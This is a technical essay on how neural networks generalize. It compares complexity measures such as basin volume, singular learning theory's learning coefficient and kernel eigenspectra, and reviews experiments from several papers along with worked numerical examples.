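This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Teney and colleagues collected the figures to study how well activations transfer between datasets, and some of the differences may come from difficulties in training. The CIFAR-10 accuracies are also not far above the 10% expected from guessing. In a related experiment with smaller networks on FashionMNIST, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of less than one point, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences if the other datasets behave similarly. Repeating the comparison with more architectures and many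 runs of each would give a firmer answer, without requiring researchers to agree first on how to measure complexity.

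## Local volume and the learning coefficient

If many nearby weight settings make a network behave in the same way, training has many chances to end at one of them. This idea leads to an argument for one particular complexity measure:

1. Training ends in a region of weight space with a probability roughly proportional to the region's volume.
2. Researchers can measure that volume.
3. The negative logarithm of the volume is therefore the complexity that determines what a network learns.

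Volume here usually means the probability that randomly drawn initial weights fall inside the region. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, split the odds of training ending in region A instead of region B into two factors:

P(A) / P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)

The density in a region is the probability that training ends there divided by the region's volume, which is the probability that the initial random draw lands there. Suppose the weights in regions A and B all fit the training data, and the regions have volumes of 10^(−6) and 10^(−9). If the densities are equal, training ends in A 1,000 times as often as in B. If the density in B is 1,000 times higher than in A, training ends in both equally often, and odds based on volume alone are off by a factor of 1,000.

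### Does SGD sample by volume?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) directly tested the claim about training in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a fully connected network a million times, from different random weights, to tell even from odd digits in 10,000 MNIST images. Each time, they recorded the network's labels for the same 100 test images and treated the list of labels as a function. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible lists.

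They then compared how often SGD produced each function with its Bayesian posterior probability, which is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f given that they fit the training set S. For any f that fits,

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the marginal likelihood. They estimated these probabilities with the Gaussian-process approximation described earlier.

The two distributions were very similar. SGD and random sampling had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. The two probabilities of a function typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function that fits the training data has a probability of about 10^(−30). SGD had a test error of 1.88% and random sampling 1.61%, so SGD did not generalise better. The correlation between the two probabilities was also strong for convolutional networks,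 LSTMs and other optimisers, including Adam.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because both methods label about 98 of the 100 images correctly, and Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were nearly independent. The probability of a whole list therefore depends mostly on how often each image is mislabelled, so the two methods will mostly agree if the same images are hard for both. Similar accuracy does not guarantee this. They also tested the neural tangent kernel, an idealised form of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. Its error was 1.69%, but the functions it produced covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs.

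The experiment cannot show whether volume predicts how often SGD finds the rare functions that neither method produced. Mingard and colleagues also describe smaller differences that depend on the optimiser, batch size and learning rate, but such differences can be large. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Das and colleagues, replacing SGD with Adam greatly changed how much the size of the initial weights affected test accuracy. For a given size of initial weights, the volumes are the same under both optimisers, so they can't explain this change.

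Scherlis and Belrose think training probably doesn't sample exactly from the Bayesian posterior. They illustrate this with a bowl-shaped loss. Suppose the bowl's curvature is four times as large in one direction as in another, and the initial weights are equally spread out in both. Bayesian sampling would leave the weights at most twice as spread out in the flatter direction as in the steeper one. Gradient descent with very small steps shrinks the spread in each direction exponentially, at a rate proportional to the curvature. By the time the spread in the flatter direction has shrunk to 37% of its original size, the spread in the steeper one has shrunk to 2%, so the weights are about 20 times as spread out in the flatter direction.

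They therefore defend a weaker claim, the basin volume hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, training can distribute weights unevenly within a low-loss region, as long as the probability of ending in each region follows its volume.

### Random weights against gradient descent

If volume explains generalization, randomly drawn weights that fit the training data should do about as well on new data as weights found by gradient descent. Earlier tests of this prediction gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until they found some that fit training sets of up to 32 examples, and the resulting networks generalized worse than those trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets and a method from molecular simulation, and found that typical weights that fit the data often did as well as SGD or better.

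Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied training sets of intermediate size in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. They used small convolutional networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1, so volume is a count of weight settings. The smallest of these networks has 75,958 weights, and drawing settings at random until one fits 600 examples would take far too long.

They instead used the Wang-Landau algorithm from statistical physics. The algorithm keeps an estimate, g, of how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. At each step it proposes flipping a few weights. It accepts the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if that ratio exceeds 1. It then raises g for the combination it has reached, which makes it less likely to return there. The search therefore keeps moving towards rare combinations, including settings that fit every training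 example. The longest run took nearly four weeks.

The table gives results for their base network. The figure for random sampling is the most common test accuracy among weights that fit all the training data. GD is gradient descent using the whole training set at every step.

| Dataset | Training examples | Random sampling | GD | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
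| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Three networks, two datasets and two training methods give 12 comparisons. The advantage of gradient training shrank in all 12 as the number of examples rose from 30 to 300. From 300 to 600, it shrank in eight and grew in four. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce and the architecture's bias matters more as data accumulate, which would explain why the earlier tests disagreed.

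Gradient training was still more accurate in every comparison at 600 examples, by 5 to 14 percentage points. A gap measured in percentage points tends to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. On MNIST, the base network made 1.7 times as many errors with random weights as with GD at 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many at 600. Relative to SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. So the trend is less clear in error rates, and the experiment doesn't establish that gradient training's advantage would disappear with more data. Networks with continuous weights might also behave differently.

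Whether volume is enough to predict what training finds may also depend on the architecture, and there is no general rule yet for when it is. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved that in matrix factorization, random sampling generalizes worse as the layers get wider and better as the network gets deeper. They describe this as the first case where random sampling is provably inferior to gradient descent. In the binary networks, however, greater width slightly improved the accuracy of random sampling in five of six cases.

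### Measuring volume in millions of dimensions

For networks with continuous weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume of a region around a single trained network, which they call the anchor. They measure changes in behaviour by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The region includes only weights whose average KL divergence from the anchor is below a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits). It is a star domain, which means that a straight line from the anchor to any point in the region stays inside it.

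The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a random direction in weight space.
2. Search along it for the distance r at which the KL divergence reaches the cutoff.
3. Add up the probability of the initial weights along this line, giving more weight to points further out, because a cone around the line widens with distance.
4. Repeat for many directions, average the results and multiply by the surface area of a sphere.

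If we ignore the distribution of initial weights, each direction contributes an amount proportional to rⁿ, where r is how far the direction reaches and n is the number of weights. With millions of weights, a direction that reaches 1% further than another contributes many thousands of orders of magnitude more. The average over directions is correct in principle, but the directions that dominate it are so rare that a realistic sample will miss them.

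Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. It has the same volume as a ball of radius √10, or about 3.16. A random direction has components along all the axes, and the short axes limit the distance to the boundary to about 1.41. An estimate based on that distance is therefore too small by a factor of roughly (3.16/1.41)^1000, or about 350 orders of magnitude.

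Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error with importance sampling. They draw flat directions more often, then divide each result by a factor that exactly offsets the extra draws. If they knew the axes of the ellipsoid, every direction would give the correct volume. For real networks, they estimate which directions are flat from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already stores. The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 10^(−m), so if a correction gives a larger estimate, that estimate is almost certainly better.

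With this correction, they estimate a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 that random initial weights would reproduce Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters. They say they don't know how close such estimates are to the true volume.

Even an exact local volume would differ from P(f), because swapping hidden neurons gives copies of the same function elsewhere in weight space. A layer of 1,024 neurons has about 10^2,640 such copies, and the star domain around one network leaves out almost all of them. This omission hardly affects comparisons between networks with the same number of copies, but a network with duplicate or unused neurons may have a different number.

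### Volume during training and memorisation

The volume around Pythia 31M fell quickly at the start of training and then more slowly. By this measure the model became more complex as it improved, so a small volume does not by itself indicate poor generalization. Scherlis and Belrose's prediction about generalization applies only to networks that all have low training loss.

They tested it on ConvNeXt, an image network with 3.4 million parameters, which they trained on CIFAR-10 in two ways. They trained one version normally and the other with an added loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of "poison" images. Both versions fitted the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network generalized worse and ended with the smaller volume.

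For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other network's only after about 30,000 steps, around the time the losses on the validation images and the poison images diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poison term at first only slowed learning, and that memorisation came later.

The difference in volume was visible even on the ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved almost identically, so training loss could not have revealed it. But this is one comparison between two networks, one of which was deliberately made to generalize badly. It doesn't show how well volume would rank many ordinary networks whose generalization gaps differ by a few points.

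### Using volume to compare architectures

EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose developed the estimator, also tried to reproduce the findings of *Neural Redshift* using local volume instead of Fourier frequency and LZ complexity. The team tested random networks with one to five added layers, five activation functions (ReLU, GELU, tanh, sigmoid and Gaussian) and weights from about 0.3 to 3 times the usual size. They measured volume for 100 random seeds in each setting.

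The team did not find that adding layers or enlarging the weights reduced local volume. Such a reduction would be expected, at least with activations such as tanh, if local volume measured the same property as the earlier scores. When the team trained networks on modular addition, volume generally fell during training, but it did not predict which networks would learn. ReLU and GELU networks had similar volumes, yet more of the GELU networks eventually generalized (grokked). The team concluded that it was "unlikely that one single measure can faithfully capture the inductive bias."

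The failure to reproduce *Neural Redshift* has several possible explanations. Frequency measures how fast a function's output changes with the input, while local volume depends on how fast it changes with the weights, and a network could be sensitive to one but not the other. Deeper networks also have more weights, so their volumes are probabilities in higher-dimensional spaces and are hard to compare. Finally, the team describes drawing directions uniformly at random and doesn't mention importance sampling. If they left it out, their estimates could be far too low, by amounts that differ between architectures.

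The result for ReLU and GELU is evidence against using volume to summarise an architecture, since architectures with similar volumes learned differently. It does not refute the basin volume hypothesis, which compares solutions *within* one architecture. For example, the solutions that ReLU and GELU networks reach could have equal volumes while memorising solutions take up much more of the weight space in ReLU networks than in GELU networks. To test this, researchers would have to measure the volumes of both kinds of solution in each architecture and compare their ratio with how often training finds each kind.

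### The learning coefficient

Local volume depends on how much change in behaviour or loss one allows. The learning coefficient measures how fast that volume shrinks as the allowed change shrinks. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define a version for a single solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss. As ε approaches 0,

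V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m − 1)

Here λ is the local learning coefficient, m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. When m is 1, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so it takes λ more bits to specify a good enough set of weights.

If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, each weight adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient λ, so a network with d weights has λ = d/2. A separate direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of distance adds only 1/4, and one in which the loss stays constant adds nothing. A low λ therefore means the data constrain the weights in few directions or only weakly.

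The learning coefficient avoids the rescaling problem that affects sharpness. In the earlier example with loss (uv − 1)², the coefficient is 1/2 both at u = v = 1 and at u = 10, v = 0.1. Lau and colleagues prove that the coefficient stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables near the solution.

The coefficient matters because it appears in a formula for Bayesian learning. With n training examples, the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood of the region around a solution is approximately

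n·L + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + constant

where L is the solution's average training loss. Suppose two solutions have equal loss and a multiplicity of 1, but coefficients of 10 and 12. With 10,000 examples, a Bayesian learner favours the first by a factor of about 10,000² = 10^8, ignoring the constants. If the second has a slightly lower loss, though, its advantage grows in proportion to n and eventually outweighs the difference in λ, which counts only in proportion to ln n.

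### Equal coefficients, unequal volumes

The same formula contains a second number, the multiplicity. Its effect can be seen by comparing two losses on the unit square 0 ≤ x, y ≤ 1. For the loss x², the points with a loss below ε form a strip of width √ε along one edge, with area √ε. For x²y², they form a strip along each of two edges and a curved region near the corner where the strips meet, with total area √ε·(1 + ½ ln 1/ε).

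Both losses have a learning coefficient of 1/2, but the multiplicity is 1 for x² and 2 for x²y².

| Loss threshold ε | Area for x² | Area for x²y² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.056 | 5.6 |
| 10^(−8) | 0.00010 | 0.0010 | 10.2 |
| 10^(−12) | 0.0000010 | 0.000015 | 14.8 |

The ratio grows without bound as ε shrinks, so no choice of the constant c can make up for leaving out m. The learning coefficient therefore does not determine volume, even in the small-ε limit used to define it.

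The constant factor in the volume also matters at any threshold used in practice. The losses x² and 100x² have the same learning coefficient and multiplicity, but at ε = 0.0001 the area below the threshold is 0.010 for x² and 0.001 for 100x².

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) relate both the learning coefficient λ and its multiplicity m to compression. They construct a code that first describes a model and then uses it to describe n examples. This code is longer than the best code for someone who already knows the true distribution by λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n, plus a bounded term. For λ = 1/2, m = 2 and n = 10,000, the first term is 4.6 nats and the second subtracts 2.2, almost half of it. If λ is 1,000 instead, the first term is 9,210 nats and the same correction is negligible. Leaving out the multiplicity may therefore cause little error in large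 networks, unless their multiplicities are also large.

The exponent may leave out most of the differences that show up in local volume. In Scherlis and Belrose's measurements, the volume around a network with n weights shrank roughly as ε^(n/2), the rate for a purely quadratic function. That exponent is the same for every network with n weights, so the difference between the poisoned and ordinary versions of ConvNeXt must have come mainly from the constant c, which the learning coefficient does not include. Scherlis and Belrose suspect they found n/2, the maximum exponent, because they used KL divergence instead of the training loss, or because they measured volume with a Gaussian distribution.

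### Skalse's criticism

Low-coefficient solutions eventually dominate a Bayesian learner's posterior, and some advocates of singular learning theory took this to explain why neural networks tend to learn simple functions. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, objected that a solution with a low coefficient need not compute a simple function. A learner's inductive bias depends on its prior over weights and its parameter-function map. The theory's general theorems hold for almost any prior and map, so they can't by themselves explain why neural networks generalize better than other models with as many parameters. Skalse added that classical theory already explains why learners generalize from unlimited data, and that the puzzle is why networks generalize from limited data.

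Skalse's example is a polynomial with 15 parameters. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, a product of five. The constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit the only training example, f(1) = 1. Skalse argued that the more complex x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient, because one can change many parameters without changing the function.

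The example doesn't work as stated. To reproduce either function on all inputs, five polynomial coefficients must be correct. Each adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient λ whether its correct value is 0 or 1, so λ is 5/2 for both functions. However, their multiplicities differ. Each polynomial coefficient is a product of parameters, and a product of k parameters can have a multiplicity of up to k if it must equal 0, but has a multiplicity of 1 if it must equal 1. Combining the five products gives a maximum multiplicity of 11 for the constant function and 7 for x⁴, so the simpler function has more volume around it.

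But the one-parameter model f(x) = (1 − w²)x⁴ supports Skalse's general point. The function is 0 everywhere at w = 1 and x⁴ at w = 0. Near w = 1, the squared error relative to the zero function rises quadratically, which gives a coefficient of 1/2. Near w = 0, the squared error relative to x⁴ rises only as w⁴, which gives 1/4. Both functions fit the training example f(0) = 0, but x⁴ has the lower coefficient even though it is more complex.

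In the discussion below the post, Daniel Murfet, a co-author of Lau's paper, said he thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than examples can generalize at all. He agreed that it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data, and Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism.

Other replies defended a link between the coefficient and simplicity in real networks. One noted that every parameter setting of the polynomial model has the same symmetries, whereas a neural network can have extra freedom at simple functions. For example, a ReLU network with one input computes a line with bends. If two neighbouring pieces have the same slope, the bend between them disappears, and its location can move along the line without changing the function. Another reply considered a network with four hidden neurons learning from data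 generated by a network with three. The larger network has a spare neuron and many ways to make it irrelevant, which lowers λ. It would not have this freedom if the data came from a network with four hidden neurons.

Skalse accepted that low coefficients almost certainly correlate with simple functions in neural networks. But the explanation then depends on how networks represent functions, which the general theory does not describe. These replies also use λ to score solutions within a given architecture. As Skalse pointed out, the same function can have a high coefficient in one architecture and a low one in another.

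The total volume of the region around a solution affects only the constant in the formula for the marginal likelihood. One reply made this point to correct the common description of the theory as favouring solutions with large regions around them. The learning coefficient, λ, measures how many extra bits it takes to make an almost correct solution slightly more accurate. The argument that training lands in regions in proportion to their volume therefore supports local volume as a complexity measure more directly than it supports λ.

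### Estimates for real networks

Nobody can compute λ exactly for most networks, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by disturbing the weights. Their method adds noise to gradient steps, pulls the weights back towards the trained solution w* and records the average loss along the way:

estimated λ = nβ · (average loss − loss at w*)

The inverse temperature β, set to 1/ln n, controls how strongly the method favours low loss. For the loss x²/2, the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ). The formula multiplies this by nβ, which gives the correct learning coefficient of 1/2.

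The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, which are among the few networks whose true coefficients are known. Lau and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated coefficient and raised test accuracy, even though the training loss was near zero in every run. Because the true coefficients of these networks are unknown, they recommend comparing estimates only between networks trained in similar ways.

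Urdshals and colleagues checked the estimates on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's weights to a limited number of values and found the fewest that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Theory predicts that a model with a higher coefficient needs finer rounding. Across a wide range of training checkpoints, the required number of values rose linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit).

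This is weaker support than the figure suggests, because both quantities generally rose during training. The curves looked similar when the researchers replaced the coefficient with the number of training steps, so any other quantity that grows steadily during training might fit almost as well. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that the estimates depend on the method's settings and may differ systematically from the true values.

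In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how Pythia-1B matches brackets. They estimated learning coefficients for each of its 144 components (attention heads and feedforward blocks) at 154 checkpoints. With standard settings, the usual estimation method moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the area around the trained solution. When the weights were pulled back strongly enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the strength of the pull.

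The researchers avoided this by accepting only small disturbances that preserved the predictions. Within that region, the estimate depended almost entirely on the loss's curvature in each direction. In effect, it counted the directions with curvature above a threshold, which falls as the inverse temperature rises. The curvatures had no gap between large and small values, so the count never levelled off. Over the highest part of the range they tested, a hundredfold rise in the inverse temperature multiplied the estimate by about 15. The theory defines λ as a limit, but in this model the measured value depended on the inverse temperature, which the researchers had to choose.

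Ji and colleagues still found that, at the final checkpoint, removing a component tended to change the predictions more when its estimated coefficient was higher. The rank correlation was 0.64 on their artificial bracket strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

For the 26 components that carry out the bracket task, changes during training in the effect of removing a component had a median correlation of 0.56 with changes in the total curvature, but 0.09 with changes in the high-temperature count. Ji and colleagues explain that these components gained influence by strengthening directions that were already constrained, which raises the total curvature but adds no new directions to the count.

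## Kernel regression, where the bias can be written out in full

Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. Its inductive bias is a list of patterns with a number for each, and researchers can use this list to calculate how well the method will do on a given target. Very wide neural networks can behave in almost the same way, so the theory also shows what would be lost by describing their bias with a single number.

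### Predicting from similarity

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the n training inputs,

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

and chooses the weights a₁ to aₙ so that f matches the training labels. An optional ridge penalty allows small errors on the training data in exchange for a function with a smaller norm.

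Suppose the only two inputs, s = 1 and s = −1, are equally common, and the kernel is K(s, s′) = 1 + ss′/4. Each input has a similarity of 1.25 to itself and 0.75 to the other. If the only training example is s = 1 with label 1, the weight has to be 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the prediction for s = −1 is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

Neural networks have a kernel too. A small gradient step on a training example x′ changes the network's output at another input x in proportion to the error at x′ multiplied by

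K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output at x changes with each weight. This is the neural tangent kernel. It usually changes during training, because the gradients depend on the weights. But as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the weights of a very wide network barely move if the initial weights have the usual scale. Many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output, while the gradients stay almost the same. In the limit of infinite width, gradient descent on the squared loss gives the same function as kernel regression with the initial kernel. Researchers call this lazy training.

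### Patterns and eigenvalues

Every kernel has a set of patterns, called eigenfunctions, that it only rescales. If φ is an eigenfunction, averaging K(x, x′)φ(x′) over inputs x′ from the data distribution gives λφ(x), where λ is its eigenvalue. In the two-input example, the eigenfunctions are the constant 1, with eigenvalue (1.25 + 0.75)/2 = 1, and s, with eigenvalue (1.25 − 0.75)/2 = 1/4.

Kernel regression learns an eigenfunction from fewer examples when its eigenvalue is larger. For inputs spread evenly around a circle and a kernel that depends only on the distance between them, the eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves. For a fully connected network on strings of bits, they are the parities of sets of bits. The eigenfunctions depend on the data distribution as well as the architecture, because their definition averages over inputs.

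Unlike the ReLU networks discussed earlier, kernel regression without a ridge penalty always minimizes a known norm. If cᵢ is the amount of pattern i in a function, it returns the fitting function with the lowest value of

Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ

The function learned in the example is 0.8 + 0.2s, which scores 0.64 + 0.04/0.25 = 0.8. The constant function 1 also fits the training example but scores 1. One number per function therefore ranks the candidates perfectly, but calculating it requires all the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions.

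### A fixed budget

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the average test error of kernel regression. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derived an equivalent formula in terms of "learnability", which is roughly the share of a pattern that the learner recovers when that pattern is the target. The learnability of pattern i is

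Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + k)

where, without a ridge penalty, the constant k takes the value that makes all the learnabilities add up to n, the number of training examples. A pattern with an eigenvalue far above k has a learnability near 1, and one with an eigenvalue far below k has a learnability near 0.

The learnabilities add up to n, the number of training examples. Raising one pattern's eigenvalue raises its learnability and lowers that of the others. The formula for an individual Lᵢ is an approximation, but Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved that the total is exactly n for every training set on which the kernel can fit any choice of labels. They describe this as a stronger version of the no-free-lunch theorem because it averages over one complete set of patterns instead of all possible targets.

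Suppose a kernel has ten patterns with eigenvalue 1 and 10,000 with eigenvalue 0.001. With 100 training examples, k is about 0.109. The ten strong patterns have a learnability of 0.90 each and use about 9 of the 100 units. The other 91 units are divided among the 10,000 weak patterns, which have a learnability of only 0.009 each.

The budget also explains why parity is hard for these learners. With 21 bits, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) parities of an odd number of bits. The parity of all 21 has the lowest learnability of these, so its share of the budget is at most n/2²⁰. Simon, Dickens and colleagues' bound then implies that the squared error can't fall below 0.25 with fewer than about 524,000 examples. The bound applies to every kernel that stays the same when the inputs are rotated, including the tangent kernels of fully connected networks.

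### Same eigenvalues, opposite errors

The predicted test error is

[Σ (1 − Lᵢ)²cᵢ² + σ²] / (1 − Σ Lᵢ²/n)

where cᵢ is now the amount of pattern i in the target and σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. The denominator measures how much the learner overfits.

Take the eigenvalues 1 and 1/4, one training example and no noise. Then k = 1/2, because

1/(1 + 1/2) + (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 2/3 + 1/3 = 1

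The denominator is 1 − 4/9 − 1/9 = 4/9. The predicted error is (1/3)²/(4/9) = 0.25 if the target is the first pattern and (2/3)²/(4/9) = 1 if it is the second. A learner that always answers 0 would also have an error of 1 on the second pattern. Canatar and colleagues' formula gives the same two predicted errors.

Swapping the two patterns' eigenvalues gives the first pattern 1/4 and the second 1. In the two-input example, the new kernel is 1/4 + ss′. The set of eigenvalues is unchanged, so any scalar computed from it, including the sum, ratio and entropy, is unchanged too, but the errors for the two patterns are swapped.

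One training example is far too few for the theory to be accurate, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic. But the two-input example is small enough to work out exactly. With the original kernel and the constant function as the target, the prediction of 0.6 for the unseen input is off by 0.4, so the average squared error over the two inputs is 0.08.

| Kernel | Method | Error if the target is the constant 1 | Error if the target is s |
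|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + ss′/4 | Formula | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 + ss′/4 | Exact | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 1/4 + ss′ | Formula | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 + ss′ | Exact | 1.28 | 0.08 |

The formula is very inaccurate in each case, but the exact errors also swap. The exact learnabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, which still add up to 1.

As with the two learners that had the same average complexity, the biases match in amount but differ in direction. So no number computed from the eigenvalues alone can pass the strong test for summarising an architecture. Describing the bias requires both the eigenvalues and the eigenfunctions, and predicting the error also requires knowing how much of each eigenfunction the target contains.

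The formula is much more accurate with realistic amounts of data. In *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) proved explicit bounds on its approximation error, under conditions on the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions. The formula's predictions also closely matched their experiments on handwritten digits, with up to 20,000 training images.

### Task-model alignment

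Canatar and colleagues measure how well a target suits a kernel by ordering the patterns from highest eigenvalue to lowest and adding up the share of the target in the first pattern, the first two, and so on. They call this running total task-model alignment. They proved that, for a given kernel and data distribution, if one target's total is always higher than another's, the first target's error is a smaller fraction of its error with no training data at every training-set size.

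They tested this idea with the tangent kernel of a two-layer network on two tasks, telling handwritten 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both sets of images, but the error fell much faster for 0s and 1s. The running total also rose faster on that task, so alignment explained the difference in error when the eigenvalues could not.

Alignment is a curve, and reducing it to one number can misrank two targets, because which one is easier can depend on the amount of data. Suppose the eigenvalues fall steeply, and half of target A is in the first pattern and half in the hundredth, while all of target B is in the tenth. With only enough data to learn the first few patterns, A has about half of its original error left and B has nearly all of it. With enough data to learn the first twenty, A still has half of its error left and B has almost none.

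### When one number is enough

The usual scalar summary of a kernel is its effective dimension,

d(γ) = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ)

which roughly counts the patterns with eigenvalues above a chosen threshold γ. At γ = 1/4, both kernels in the two-input example have an effective dimension of 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The threshold has to be the same for all the kernels in a comparison. If one used each kernel's own k instead, the effective dimension without a ridge penalty would always be n.

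Effective dimension can be used to bound how much a learner overfits. An error bound in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* (2021) has one term for the error due to noise in the training data, which grows with effective dimension, and another for the parts of the target that the kernel struggles to represent. If the second term is small for every kernel being compared, effective dimension may be enough to compare their bounds. *Effective Dimension Governs Generalization in Quantum Kernel Vision Models* (2026) bounds the generalization gap by a quantity that grows as √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the effective dimension and n is the number of training examples. The kernels it compares differ mainly in the amount of noise in a quantum circuit, and more noise lowers their effective dimension.

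A single number, N, also describes a kernel completely for this purpose if the kernel has N patterns with equal eigenvalues and the target contains only those patterns. With n examples, each pattern has a learnability of n/N. Without noise or a ridge penalty, the predicted error falls to a fraction 1 − n/N of its starting value, whichever of the patterns the target contains. With 1,000 patterns and 250 examples, 75% of the error remains.

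If the target is pure noise, its make-up doesn't matter either. The predicted error is then the noise variance divided by 1 − Σ Lᵢ²/n, so it depends on the learnabilities only through the sum of their squares.

A different kind of scalar can score a trained model. With a ridge penalty of δ, the theory predicts that the test error is the training error multiplied by (nk/δ)². This factor depends on the eigenvalues but not on the target, which affects the predicted test error only through the training error. Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved that a standard method called generalized cross-validation estimates the test error accurately from the training data alone, under conditions like those for the main formula. This single number works well, but it applies only to one kernel and one task, so it can't be used to predict how the same kernel would do on a different target.

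If both the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's coefficients follow power laws, two exponents are enough to predict how fast the error falls with more data. *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (2021) uses one exponent for the kernel's capacity and one for the target's difficulty. The second exponent depends on the kernel's eigenfunctions because it describes how the target divides among them.

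### Networks that change their kernel

All of this assumes that the kernel stays fixed. Most successful networks learn features, so their kernel changes during training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues note that fixed-kernel theory often greatly overestimates how much data such networks need. Even an infinitely wide network learns features if one shrinks its output enough at the start, because its weights then have to move further. The theory may still be a good approximation for fine-tuning language models, since recent evidence suggests that the kernel changes little during fine-tuning.

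In some cases, researchers can work out how the kernel changes. Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, studied a two-layer network trained on a target that depends on only one direction in the input. After one large gradient step, the new kernel is approximately the old one applied to inputs stretched along that direction. This raises the eigenvalues of eigenfunctions aligned with the target. It also mixes some of the leading eigenfunctions, so assigning new eigenvalues to the old eigenfunctions would not fully describe the change.

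Feature learning can also change the order in which a learner picks up patterns. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a fixed-kernel learner with a feature learner, both learning from examples in the input. With d input dimensions, the kernel learner needed about d examples for the linear part of the target and about d² for the quadratic part, or roughly 100 and 10,000 when d = 100. The feature learner recovered both parts at the same time.

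A network that learns features may still end up equivalent to kernel regression with a different kernel. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, proved this for infinitely wide networks trained with weight decay or added noise. On photographs of airplanes and cars, the adapted kernels had lower test loss than the fixed ones, except over a narrow range of small training set sizes. Without weight decay or noise, the trained network didn't match kernel regression with its final kernel.

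Eigenvalues and eigenfunctions can still describe the trained network, but they now depend on the training labels. This makes them much less useful for prediction, because one has to work out the effects of training to find them. The error formula also doesn't carry over directly, since it assumes a kernel chosen independently of the training labels.

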